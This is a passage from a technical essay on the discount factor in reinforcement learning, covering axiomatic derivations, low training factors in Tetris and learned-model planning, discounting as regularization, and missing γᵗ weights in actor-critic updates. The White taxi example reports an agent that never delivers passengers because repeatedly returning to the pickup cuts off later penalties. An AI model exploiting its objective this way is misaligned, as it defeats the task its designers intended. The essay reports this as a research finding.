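Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, doubt the independence axiom when the periods are generations. They point out that Koopmans needs it to get from a general recursive formula to constant discounting. Suppose the present generation has a welfare of 10 and all later ones have 1, and the present generation can give up 1 to raise every later one to 1.05. At γ = 0.9, this sacrifice lowers the discounted total from 19 to 18.45. Asheim and colleagues propose that such a sacrifice cannot make things worse if the present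 generation remains better off than the later ones. They prove that this condition conflicts with the independence axiom, but not with stationarity.

### Pitis's seven axioms

Koopmans's programs contain no chance and no further decisions, while a learning agent faces both. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from preferences over *prospects*. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The axioms apply to prospects and to gambles over them:

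1. *Asymmetry.* Nobody prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. *Negative transitivity.* If p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r.
3. *Independence.* If p is better than q, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of r.
4. *Continuity.* If p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q, and another is worse.
5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* Two policies are equally good if they lead to the same process from the starting state, whatever they would do in situations that never arise.
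6. *Dynamic consistency.* An agent ranks its plans for the time after an action in the same way just before and just after taking that action.
7. *Horizon continuity.* Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first for ever, in the limit as n grows.

Pitis also assumes that preferences do not depend on the date or the history. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can include whatever part of the history matters, such as yesterday's dinner.

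The first four axioms give every prospect a utility U. Now fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the policies Π that the agent might follow afterwards. We can score them by their utility as seen before the action, or by their expected utility from the next state s′. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank the policies and all gambles over them in the same way. They must then be two scales for the same preferences, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so we can convert one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant:

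U(s, a, then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R(s,a) acts as a reward and the multiplier Γ(s,a) as a discount factor, which can vary with the state and action. Ordinary discounting with a fixed γ below 1 and episodic tasks with γ = 1 both satisfy all seven axioms, but the axioms don't require either.

### Walking along a cliff

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80 and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice without delay is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

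With a fixed γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because that reward plus γ times the 80 that follows has to equal 70. Likewise, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is therefore 10 − 10γ higher at each step. Over an endless walk, this makes its discounted total exactly 10 higher for any γ below 1, although the middle path is supposed to be 50 worse.

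A varying discount factor solves the problem. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, which gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for waiting and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for staying. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. Pitis doesn't explain why anyone would value the paths this way, and claims only that nothing about these values looks irrational.

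### Factors above 1

Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, where it immediately jumps down for a utility of 80. If each attempt to stay gives a reward of 25 and Γ is 1.2, the utility X of trying to stay satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. X is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, which makes the average multiplier on X 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, less than 1. The total would be infinite if the agent never tripped, but the probability of that is zero.

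Horizon continuity, which the derivation of the recursion doesn't use, limits such cases by requiring that what happens after n steps matter less and less as n grows. If there are finitely many states and the policies' utilities vary enough, the accumulated factors, weighted by the probability of each path, must shrink to zero, although individual steps can still raise the weight of the future.

Epstein (1983) had derived the same recursion with an upper limit of 1 on the factor. In that framework, people must have preferences over any sequence of events, including an endless repetition of one action. If that action's factor were above 1, adding more repetitions before another sequence would make the utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible. A chess player can't repeat the same opening pawn move forever, so preferences don't need to cover that sequence.

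### The optimizing MDP

The usual model in reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and a fixed γ, is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Although it can't represent all the preferences on the cliff, Pitis proves that it can always reproduce the best policy and its utility. The trick is to choose the rewards to fit. Let U\*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and U\*(s′) the utility of acting optimally from the next state. The reward is then

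R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γ E[U\*(s′)]

The optimal policy gets its correct utility because the later terms cancel out. This works for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, so optimal behavior alone reveals nothing about the discount factor. Other policies can get very wrong values:

| Policy on the cliff | True utility | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
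| Start high, jump down twice | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, stay there | 50 | 60 | −30 | −930 |
| Start high, jump once, stay in the middle | −2 | 70 | −20 | −920 |

The errors matter if the agent doesn't find the best policy. Suppose it starts on the high path and never discovers the jump from the middle path to the low path. It should stay on the high path, for a utility of 50, but at any of these discount factors it would rather jump to the middle path, for a utility of −2. Pitis shows that the errors disappear as a policy's value approaches the optimum in every state, but that before then, a change that raises value can lower utility. Pitis also thinks that general goals may be too complex for any intelligent agent to pursue optimally.

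### White's taxi

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had already let the discount factor depend on the state, the action and the next state, for practical reasons. A programmer can set it to 0 on the last step of an episode and let the agent continue directly into the next one, so the same algorithm handles both episodic and continuing tasks. The zero is part of the goal because it means that rewards in the next episode don't count towards this one.

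In White's experiment, a taxi had to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Most steps carried a penalty of 1, turns added an extra penalty, and that extra penalty was twice as large with the passenger on board. With a discount factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi found the best route, with a total reward of −7.7. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, it made fewer turns before the pickup but more afterwards, when they were penalized more, for a total of −8. When White applied the zero factor whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never delivered anyone. It kept leaving and coming back, because each return cut off all later penalties.

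A constant discount factor should in theory lead to the same route as the 0.1, but numerical imprecision produced a worse one. The 0.1 is therefore a training device, since nobody cares 90% less about the journey once the passenger is on board, and a program with perfect calculations wouldn't need it. A varying discount factor can thus be part of the goal at some steps and a training device at others.

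### The axioms of Bowling and colleagues

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when we can express a goal as maximizing a sum of rewards. They start from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over gambles between those histories.

The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are already enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history after it minus the utility before it. These rewards add up to the total utility, without any discount factor. But an agent would have to remember everything to compute them, so Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that lets the reward depend only on the latest step. If we put the same experience t in front of two histories A and B, the difference between them must change by a fixed multiple:

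u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

This axiom is called *temporal γ-indifference* because it is stated as indifference between two gambles. If γ(t) is 1 and the agent has an even chance of getting either of two histories, it doesn't care which one step t delays. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when the utility of a history is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the first step and h is the rest.

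This is close to the recursion that Pitis derived, but with γ(t) between 0 and 1. The axiom itself includes this bound. Without it, the axiom would require only that putting the same experience in front of two histories never changes which is better, so excluding factors above 1 needs a separate reason. (Strictly, this weaker axiom also excludes a factor of 0, which would make all continuations equally good.)

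The theorem doesn't require any particular discount factor. Constant discounting satisfies the axioms, and so does a γ of 1 throughout, which Bowling and colleagues use for total and average reward. So for people whose preferences are about average reward, the result is compatible with Sutton and Barto's claim that γ has no place in defining continuing problems. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem and leaves to future work a full study of other possible assumptions about what the preferences concern.

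Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where the preferences belong to a designer. The designer can multiply the rewards by the discount factors before passing them on, so the agent maximizes the sum of the rewards it receives. A discount can then be part of the designer's goal even though the agent's objective has no γ.

### Whether anyone ought to discount

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms permit a preference for apples over bananas, but they give nobody a reason to have it. Koopmans's result goes further and requires γ to be below 1. Fonseca's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the ethical argument for the sensitivity axiom behind this requirement. Without that axiom, a planner might starve the first generation to death in return for tiny gains that last forever. But a γ of 0.999999 satisfies the axiom as well as 0.9 does, and the requirement comes from ranking programs that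 never end.

Many economists regard constant discounting as the rational standard because it keeps plans consistent over time. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, replies that stationarity compares choices made on a single day, so a person can violate it without changing their mind from one day to the next. Someone who is more patient about delays that start next year than about delays that start today violates stationarity, but nobody can exploit them if they keep to their plan.

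Callender justifies stationarity differently. If someone's preferences don't depend on whether an event is past, present or future, or on its calendar date, then those preferences are stationary and the discount rate is constant. He doubts both premises, since people's tastes change and dates such as birthdays matter. The argument also allows a rate of zero. Callender notes that the rate would have to be zero under a stricter neutrality, where delivery times don't matter at all.

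Other axioms rule out pure time preference. In *Once Upon a Time Preference*, Traeger (2012) considers someone who dislikes risk in itself, apart from any dislike of ups and downs in consumption. This person ranks gambles the same way now and later, and won't pay to learn something early if the information can't affect any decision. Traeger proves that their rate of pure time preference must be zero. Roughly, a discount makes next year's stakes look smaller from today, and smaller stakes call for less caution, so the person would accept gambles in advance that they would reject when the time came. They still give the future less weight, but only when its outcome is uncertain.

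Traeger's person also shows that a factor in Pitis's recursion can come entirely from attitude to risk, with no time preference. Let w be their total welfare over a finite life, and suppose they maximize the expected value of −e^(−ξw), where ξ (xi) measures their dislike of risk. An extra period with welfare u multiplies −e^(−ξw) by e^(−ξu). In the recursion, that period therefore has a reward of zero and a factor of e^(−ξu), which is below 1 for a good period and above 1 for a bad one.

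Koopmans's γ can likewise hide a private belief about hazard, since a constant hazard and a constant discount lead to the same choices.

### What a default of 0.99 expresses

We would have to derive a designer's discount factor and rewards together from their preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for preferences that satisfy their axioms. A programmer who writes down the rewards and then copies 0.99 from an earlier project has skipped this step, and can't use the axioms afterwards to show that the number was a preference.

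The γ that expresses a given preference also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions per second and 100 days at one decision per day. A programmer who doubled the decision rate would have to raise γ to about 0.995 to keep the same preference. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%, and suggests that it may be easier to ask people about long-run totals than about single-step factors.

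A designer can test whether a discount factor of 0.99 reflects their preference by considering what it implies. With ten decisions per second, it means choosing a reward of 1 now over a guaranteed reward of 150 in 50 seconds. A designer who would rather wait doesn't have this preference, although it is coherent.

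## Lowering the discount factor when data or models are poor

A designer who cares fully about distant rewards can still have a reason to train a program with a discount factor so low that those rewards barely count. If the program's estimates of distant rewards are poor, giving those rewards less weight can lead to better decisions by the designer's own standard.

Only the evaluation factor, which someone uses to judge the finished policy, is part of the goal. The designer can set the training factor to whatever value produces the best policy under the evaluation factor.

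### Five times as many lines in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall onto a board 10 squares wide, and the player scores by completing lines. A line counts the same whenever it is completed, so the evaluation factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained a program that estimates the value of a board from a limited set of its features. They trained it ten times with each of several training factors and scored the results on 100 games.

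The program removed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with a discount factor of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 when trained with a factor between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier programs of this kind removed about 6,000. The effective horizon at these lower factors is only six to eight pieces, although a game that removes 20,000 lines lasts about 50,000 pieces.

The usual analysis divides the possible loss into two parts. Write γ for the evaluation factor, β for the lower training factor and R for the largest reward. The *discount error* comes from caring too little about later rewards, and it is at most

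R/(1−γ) − R/(1−β)

The *approximation error* comes from acting on imperfect value estimates. Suppose that each round of updates introduces an error of up to a fraction ε of the largest possible return, R/(1−β). Errors carry over from round to round, and a program that acts on wrong values can lose something at every step. Each of these effects contributes another factor of 1/(1−β), so the standard bound is

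2βεR/(1−β)³

Lowering β raises the discount error but can shrink this second bound quickly. For example, with γ = 0.9, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds add up to 180 if β is also 0.9, but only to about 69 if β is 0.77.

The bound is too loose to explain the Tetris result. In the example, no policy can earn more than 10/(1−0.9) = 100, so the loss can't be 180. Petrik and Scherrer prove that the true approximation error in a given problem grows no faster than a constant divided by 1−β. The limit on the discount error grows at the same rate, so a smaller approximation error may not make up for the larger discount error. For a version of blackjack with γ = 0.999, they calculate that the standard bound may overstate the error a thousandfold.

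Their explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sporadic. Each line takes 10 squares and each piece supplies four, so a line disappears every 2.5 moves on average, while the value estimates can be wrong at every move. Discounting therefore reduces the errors from every move but reduces rewards only on moves that clear a line. If γ is 0.99 and β is 0.89, the discount error is about 36, compared with 91 if every move earned a reward of 1.

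The argument gives a reason to expect some benefit but doesn't explain a fivefold gain. With these numbers, it predicts an improvement only if the approximation error is at least 0.4/(1−γ), or 40. Perfect play is worth only about 40, so the estimates would have to be bad enough to lose nearly all of that. Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that simple bounds may not predict the best discount factor, and recommend trying several.

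Sporadic rewards don't always favor a low factor. When Samiei and colleagues spread out the rewards in their grid worlds, the best training factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969. Reducing the number of rewards per cluster from 20 to 2 also favored higher factors. In Tetris, the next line is usually well within a horizon of six pieces, but in a nearly empty grid, a program with a short horizon may not take the next reward into account.

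### Planning with a model learned from data

Too little data can also cause errors. Suppose a factory owner can sell a machine for 30 now or keep it and earn 1 per step until it breaks. The machine has a 5% chance of breaking at each step, and the owner's evaluation factor is 0.99. Keeping the machine is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 16.8, so the owner should sell.

The planner doesn't know the breakdown rate and has seen the machine run for only 20 steps. More than a third of such records contain no breakdown, and a model that copies the observed frequencies from one of these predicts that the machine will run forever. Using this wrong model with a training factor of 0.99, the planner values the machine at 100 and keeps it. With a factor of 0.95, the planner values it at 20 and sells it.

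If the machine really never broke, selling it would be a big mistake, because 30 is much less than 100. After 200 steps without a breakdown, a 5% breakdown rate would be very unlikely, and the planner could safely use 0.99, so the best training factor rises with the amount of data.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general bound with this trade-off. Their planner observes n outcomes of each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities, and then plans as if the estimates were exact. Write γₑ for the evaluation factor and γ for the training factor. If the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1−δ its loss is at most

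R(γₑ−γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

The first term is Petrik and Scherrer's discount error written as one fraction, and it is zero when γ equals γₑ. The second term comes from the estimated model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the training factor under at least one set of transition probabilities.

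Jiang and colleagues connect discounting to *overfitting*, the error of fitting accidents in the data. At γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, so only one policy can be optimal (unless there are ties), regardless of the data. They prove that raising γ never reduces the set of policies that could be optimal and that, for γ close enough to 1, this set usually contains at least A^(S−2) policies. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies the planner can choose from, the more chances it has to pick one that looks good only because of a fluke in the data.

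The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, two actions, 20 observations of each action in each state, R = 1 and a 95% guarantee, the bound on the loss at γ = γₑ = 0.99 is more than 11,000, but the loss can't exceed 100. The evidence that the trade-off matters comes from experiments.

### How the best factor rises with data

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 sequences of 10 random steps. The smallest datasets had an average of 2.5 observations per state and action, and the largest had 25. The planner built a model from each dataset and used it to find policies with training factors from 0 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues then compared the true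 values of these policies, using an evaluation factor of 0.99.

The best training factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem, but its average stayed below 0.65 even for the largest datasets. A related test evaluated the same policies in both the estimated models and the true problems. Raising γ kept improving the result in the estimated models, but in the true problems it helped up to a point and then did harm, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

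These random problems probably make short horizons look unusually good. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so the agent's first action matters little after a few steps. A planner that ignores the distant future therefore loses little in these problems, but it could lose much more in a maze. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, later examined which properties of the rewards and transitions limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

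A planner with an exact model can still be short of data if it can simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that explores a map for valuable rocks, giving the planner an accurate simulator but limiting how many futures it could try. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, and planning that far ahead would have taken too much computation, so they tried depths of up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

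They suggest choosing γ without knowing the true problem by splitting the data into three parts, planning with two of them and testing the policy on a model built from the third. Each part is used once as the test. On 10,000 random problems, none of the fixed factors 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best for every amount of data, but this method performed close to the best of them for each amount. The test can mislead when data are scarce, because a model built from a few observations contains too little randomness and a shortsighted policy may score too well on it.

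### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Statisticians often prevent overfitting by *regularization*, which adds a penalty for extreme estimates. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for a common family of learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

The simplest of these methods adjusts the value V(s) of a state after each step in proportion to the prediction error

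r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Multiplying by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)

Apart from the last term, this is the prediction error of a program that uses the evaluation factor and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, just as a penalty of λV(s)² with λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ) would. To make the two programs identical, the learning rate of the one with the penalty must also be multiplied by γ/γₑ. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, then λ is 0.05, the rewards are 10% larger and the learning rate is about 9% smaller.

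Lowering the discount factor pulls values towards zero, which is cautious only if rewards are positive. If every step gives a reward of −1, an endless future is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 and −20 at γ = 0.95, so the lower factor makes a badly understood future look better than it should.

The penalty applies each time the program updates a state, so states that are rare in the data get less of it and states that never appear get none. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover some states much better than others. They tested this on random 4 × 4 grids, where the program had to estimate values at an evaluation factor of 0.99. As expected, the benefit was largest when the data covered the states evenly. It was also larger when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid, because a short record then gives less information about the whole grid.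 For the simple method above, lowering γ helped mainly when data were scarce. For a method that solves for all the values at once, it helped with every amount of data they tried.

An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well in the grids, and using both together could work better than either alone. On simulated robots controlled by neural networks, which method did better depended on the task. For the robots, Amit and colleagues allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged the final policies by undiscounted reward. Training discount factors of around 0.99 were best with all 200,000 steps, and lower factors generally did better with fewer steps. Amit and colleagues still recommend searching for the best factor separately for each task and amount of data. Some programs instead raise γ as experience accumulates during training. Amit and colleagues trace this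 idea to 1997 and mention OpenAI Five, a 2018 system that played a video game, as a large-scale example.

The effect of uneven data is unsettled. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies programs that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Its bound favors a lower factor when the data are few or cover the relevant situations poorly, but Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped less when coverage was uneven. Both may be right, since poor coverage increases the need for caution but leaves the penalty weakest in the states where the program knows least. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because the bound describes a worst case for choosing actions, while the grid experiment measured errors in predicting the value of a fixed policy.

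More data may not help a program that can't see everything that matters. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) report that a shorter planning horizon may help, especially when the program observes only part of the state. Partial observability might also explain some of the low discount factors in Samiei and colleagues' grid worlds. Their program identified its state by its position and direction, which don't show which rewards it has already collected.

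### When a higher factor covers more of the task

Lowering γ can also give too little weight to the part of a task that matters most. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, a program adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a hidden string of bits. The effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, which covers a good run on 50 bits (about 67 steps) but not one on 100 bits (about 150 steps). Most of the steps come late in the run, when the choice of settings is especially important.

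The worse running times at high γ mentioned earlier occurred with only one of the study's three reward designs. The table gives the running times per bit of the best policies found for 300-bit strings. Lower is better, and the best possible figure is 5.75.

| Training factor | Plain reward | Reward shifted by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
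| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

With the plain reward, the program needed a discount factor close to 1. It then beat a policy that theorists had derived for this problem, which scores about 6.3, but its learning was still fairly unstable. The shifted reward subtracts a constant at every step to encourage the program to try more actions. With it, a factor of 0.99 gave the best result, and learning was steadier.

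The study tentatively suggests that the shift interferes with a high γ because adding a constant b to every reward changes the value of an endless process by b/(1−γ). A shift of −3 would lower values by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at 0.9998. This explanation is incomplete, as the study acknowledges, because the program's internal updates also became very large at 0.99, where the results were good, and eventually settled down at the higher factors.

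The study also tested PPO, a popular method that adjusts a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. Raising the discount factor did not reliably help PPO. With rewards divided by the problem size, raising it from 0.99 to 1 improved the best running time from 6.40 to 5.97 for 100 bits but slightly worsened it for 300. The study attributes the difficulty to random variation in returns. Among runs of the same length under the same policy, the variance of returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but rose steeply with run length at γ = 1. An automated search over seven settings chose a factor of 0.986 and made learning steadier, but did not find better policies for the larger problems.

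All these tests had the same goal, a short running time, but the best training factor ranged from 0.99 to 1, depending on the reward design and the size of the problem.

### The length of a time step

The discount factor used in training also depends on how often the program acts. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained programs to control a simplified simulation of a rotating detonation engine, in which one or more explosive waves run around a ring-shaped chamber. The programs change the fuel injection pressure to produce a chosen number of stable waves.

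A wave takes about 3.7 units of simulation time to go around the ring, while a change in the number of waves can take from 10 to 100. Holme and colleagues tested programs that acted as often as every 0.25 units and as rarely as every 8. The horizon of a fixed γ of 0.99 would cover 25 units of time in one case and 800 in the other. They therefore chose a horizon T in physical time and calculated the factor from the time Δt between actions:

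γ = 1 − Δt/T

The effective horizon is then T/Δt steps, which always covers T units of time. They set T to 10.

| Time between actions | γ from their rule | Effective horizon in steps | Time covered by a fixed γ of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 800 |

A discount factor of 0.2 would seem far too low in most programs, but here it covers the same physical time as 0.975. Holme and colleagues report that training worked better with this rule than with a fixed factor.

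The rule keeps the overall horizon fixed, but the weight of a reward at a given time still depends on how often the program acts. A reward 8 time units away has a weight of 0.975³² = 0.44 if the program acts every 0.25 units, and 0.2 if it acts every 8 units. The formula γ = e^(−Δt/T) would give 0.45 in both cases. The two formulas nearly agree when the steps are short.

A γ that expresses a preference or a hazard has to change with the step length, but it is less clear whether a γ used as a training device should. Holme and colleagues point out that covering the same time with shorter steps puts more actions within the horizon, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a good result. Someone who lowers γ to limit this difficulty may not want to keep the physical horizon fixed.

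They reduced the conflict by describing the engine from a viewpoint that moves with the waves. The waves then look almost still, so the program can act less often and still track them. Across their tests, programs with this moving viewpoint learned more reliably and worked over a wider range of step lengths. The change made learning easier without shortening the horizon.

### Uncertainty about the world or about the estimate

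In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, the process never ended and rewards kept coming, yet a training factor below 0.99 was useful. The reduction would therefore remain even if later rewards were certain to arrive. With an exact model, the only reason to train with a factor below the evaluation factor would be to save computation, and with unlimited data the best training factor would be the evaluation factor. By the two tests, the reduction is a training device that reflects uncertainty about the learner's estimates.

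More data alone may not remove the need to lower the discount factor. The Tetris program would still have had to describe each board by a few features, however many games it had played. The robot looking for rocks already had an exact simulator but was short of computing time.

The same reduction can still be written as a belief about the world. In the machine example, the planner's model wrongly assumes that breakdowns never happen. If the planner uses a factor of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 with this model, it gets the correct value of 16.8, because the lower factor accounts for the 5% hazard that the model omits. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that a lower factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model.

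Jiang and colleagues use a stranger translation in their proof that the list of candidate policies never shrinks. Planning at 0.9 gives the same ranking of policies as planning at 0.99 in a slower world, where at each step the agent has a 91% chance of staying in its current state and collecting the same reward again. This is a mathematical way of comparing the two factors, and training at 0.9 doesn't require believing that the world works like this.

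A single training factor is also a crude way to allow for poor estimates, because it lowers the weight of every distant reward, including those that the program can predict well. Parfit objected to the social discount rate on similar grounds. A more precise method is to shorten the horizon only where the model is bad. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how large the model's accumulated errors are around each state and sets the planning horizon to match. In the paper's experiments, this method learned policies significantly more efficiently than the standard methods it was compared with.

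A discount for poor estimates should shrink as the estimates improve, but a real hazard remains. After thousands of steps, the planner's model will include the machine's 5% breakdown rate, and the designer can raise the training factor back to 0.99. If the designer leaves it at 0.9405, the planner counts the breakdowns twice and values the machine at 9.4 instead of 16.8, so it would accept an offer of 10.

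## Actor-critic programs that discount in one place and not in another

For years, researchers trained programs to play Atari video games with a discount factor of 0.99 and ranked them by final score. A point counts the same toward that score whenever the program earns it, so the evaluation uses a discount factor of 1. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which at 15 decisions per second is less than seven seconds of a game that can last half an hour. The 0.99 therefore looks like a training device, yet many papers on such programs state that the goal is to maximize the discounted return. *AdaGamma* (2026), which proposes a discount factor γ that varies with the state, lists both roles for γ and gives 0.99 and 0.995 as the usual settings.

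The confusion also affects the code. Many popular programs include γ in one place where a discounted goal requires it but omit it from another.

### The actor, the critic and the missing weight

An *actor-critic* program has two parts. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The critic estimates the discounted value of each state. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is 10, and the program takes an action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state with an estimate of 12. At γ = 0.9, the new estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is 1.8 higher than the critic's original estimate. The program makes that action more likely in future and raises its estimate for the first state. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the critic lets the program improve its policy before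 the episode ends.

To decide how to change the actor, programs estimate a *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters θ raises the objective fastest. If the objective J is the expected discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Here t is the step number, starting from 0, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from that step on. Programs usually replace Q with the *advantage*, which is Q minus the value of the state. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

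The weight γᵗ is there because Q counts from step t, while the objective counts from the start. If a better action at step 10 adds 1 to the return from step 10, it adds only 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, to the return from step 0. Common programs leave this weight out:

E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ]

These programs discount future rewards when they estimate Q, the value of an action, so they judge each decision mainly by the rewards that soon follow it. When they update the policy, however, they give a decision late in the episode as much weight as the first one.

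| Episode | Decision | Weight in the exact gradient | Weight in the common update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, γ = 0.9 | First | 1 | 1 |
| | Last | 0.66 | 1 |
| 500 steps, γ = 0.99 | First | 1 | 1 |
| | 100 steps later | 0.37 | 1 |
| | Last | 0.0066 | 1 |

In the longer episode, the first 100 decisions have 64% of the total weight in the exact gradient and the last 100 have about 1%. In the common update, each group has 20%.

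Whether an actor-critic program should weight its policy update at step t by γ^t depends on what γ represents. The weight is needed if someone cares less about later rewards, counting from the start of the episode, but not if they are ranking Atari programs by score. With γ = 0.99 and 15 actions per second, the weight would fall to about 0.0001 after one minute of play, so the program would learn almost nothing from the rest of the game.

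If each game had a real 1% chance of ending early at every step, the number of recorded decisions at step t would already fall in proportion to γᵗ, so also weighting them by γᵗ would count that risk twice.

### A biased estimate of the discounted goal

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that several popular programs omitted γᵗ, even though some of the designers claimed their programs followed the discounted gradient without bias. He illustrated the effect with a process that moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the program does. At each step, the program picks a number and pays a penalty equal to its squared distance from the current position. The program has only one parameter, so it must aim for the same number throughout.

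Without discounting, the best number is about 0.5, the middle of the range. Discounting lowers it to about 0.45 for γ = 0.995 and 0.01 for γ = 0.5, because the early positions count for more. In Thomas's tests, programs with the γᵗ weight found these lower numbers, but programs without it stayed near 0.5 at every discount factor. The program's choices never affect its later positions, so the discounted future inside Q is the same for every action, and γ has no influence on the common update, which omits the γᵗ weight.

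Thomas still doesn't recommend restoring the weight unless the discounted goal is essential. With a low γ, the updates soon fade and the program wastes the rest of its data. But he adds that some of this waste is unavoidable. If the states that occur late in an episode never occur early, as in his example, a discounted goal requires the program to ignore them.

Thomas suggests that the common programs come closer to maximizing average reward. The common update is designed to raise the discounted values of states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. A proof in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows that this weighted average is proportional to average reward. But changing the policy also changes how often the program visits each state, and the update leaves this out. Thomas proves that the common programs he studied follow the average-reward direction if this omission makes no difference,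 for example because the actions don't affect which states come next.

In most tasks, actions with higher discounted value also earn more reward per step. The agent with two loops of five steps is an exception. At γ = 0.5, going left at the fork has the higher discounted value, so the common update makes left more likely, although going right earns twice as much per step.

*Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (Kakade, 2001) had already analysed discounting as a biased way to maximize average reward. Its bound on the average reward obtained depends on how γ compares with the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long it takes for a process's starting state to stop affecting its current state. If the effects of an action fade within 20 steps, an effective horizon of 100 steps leaves out very little.

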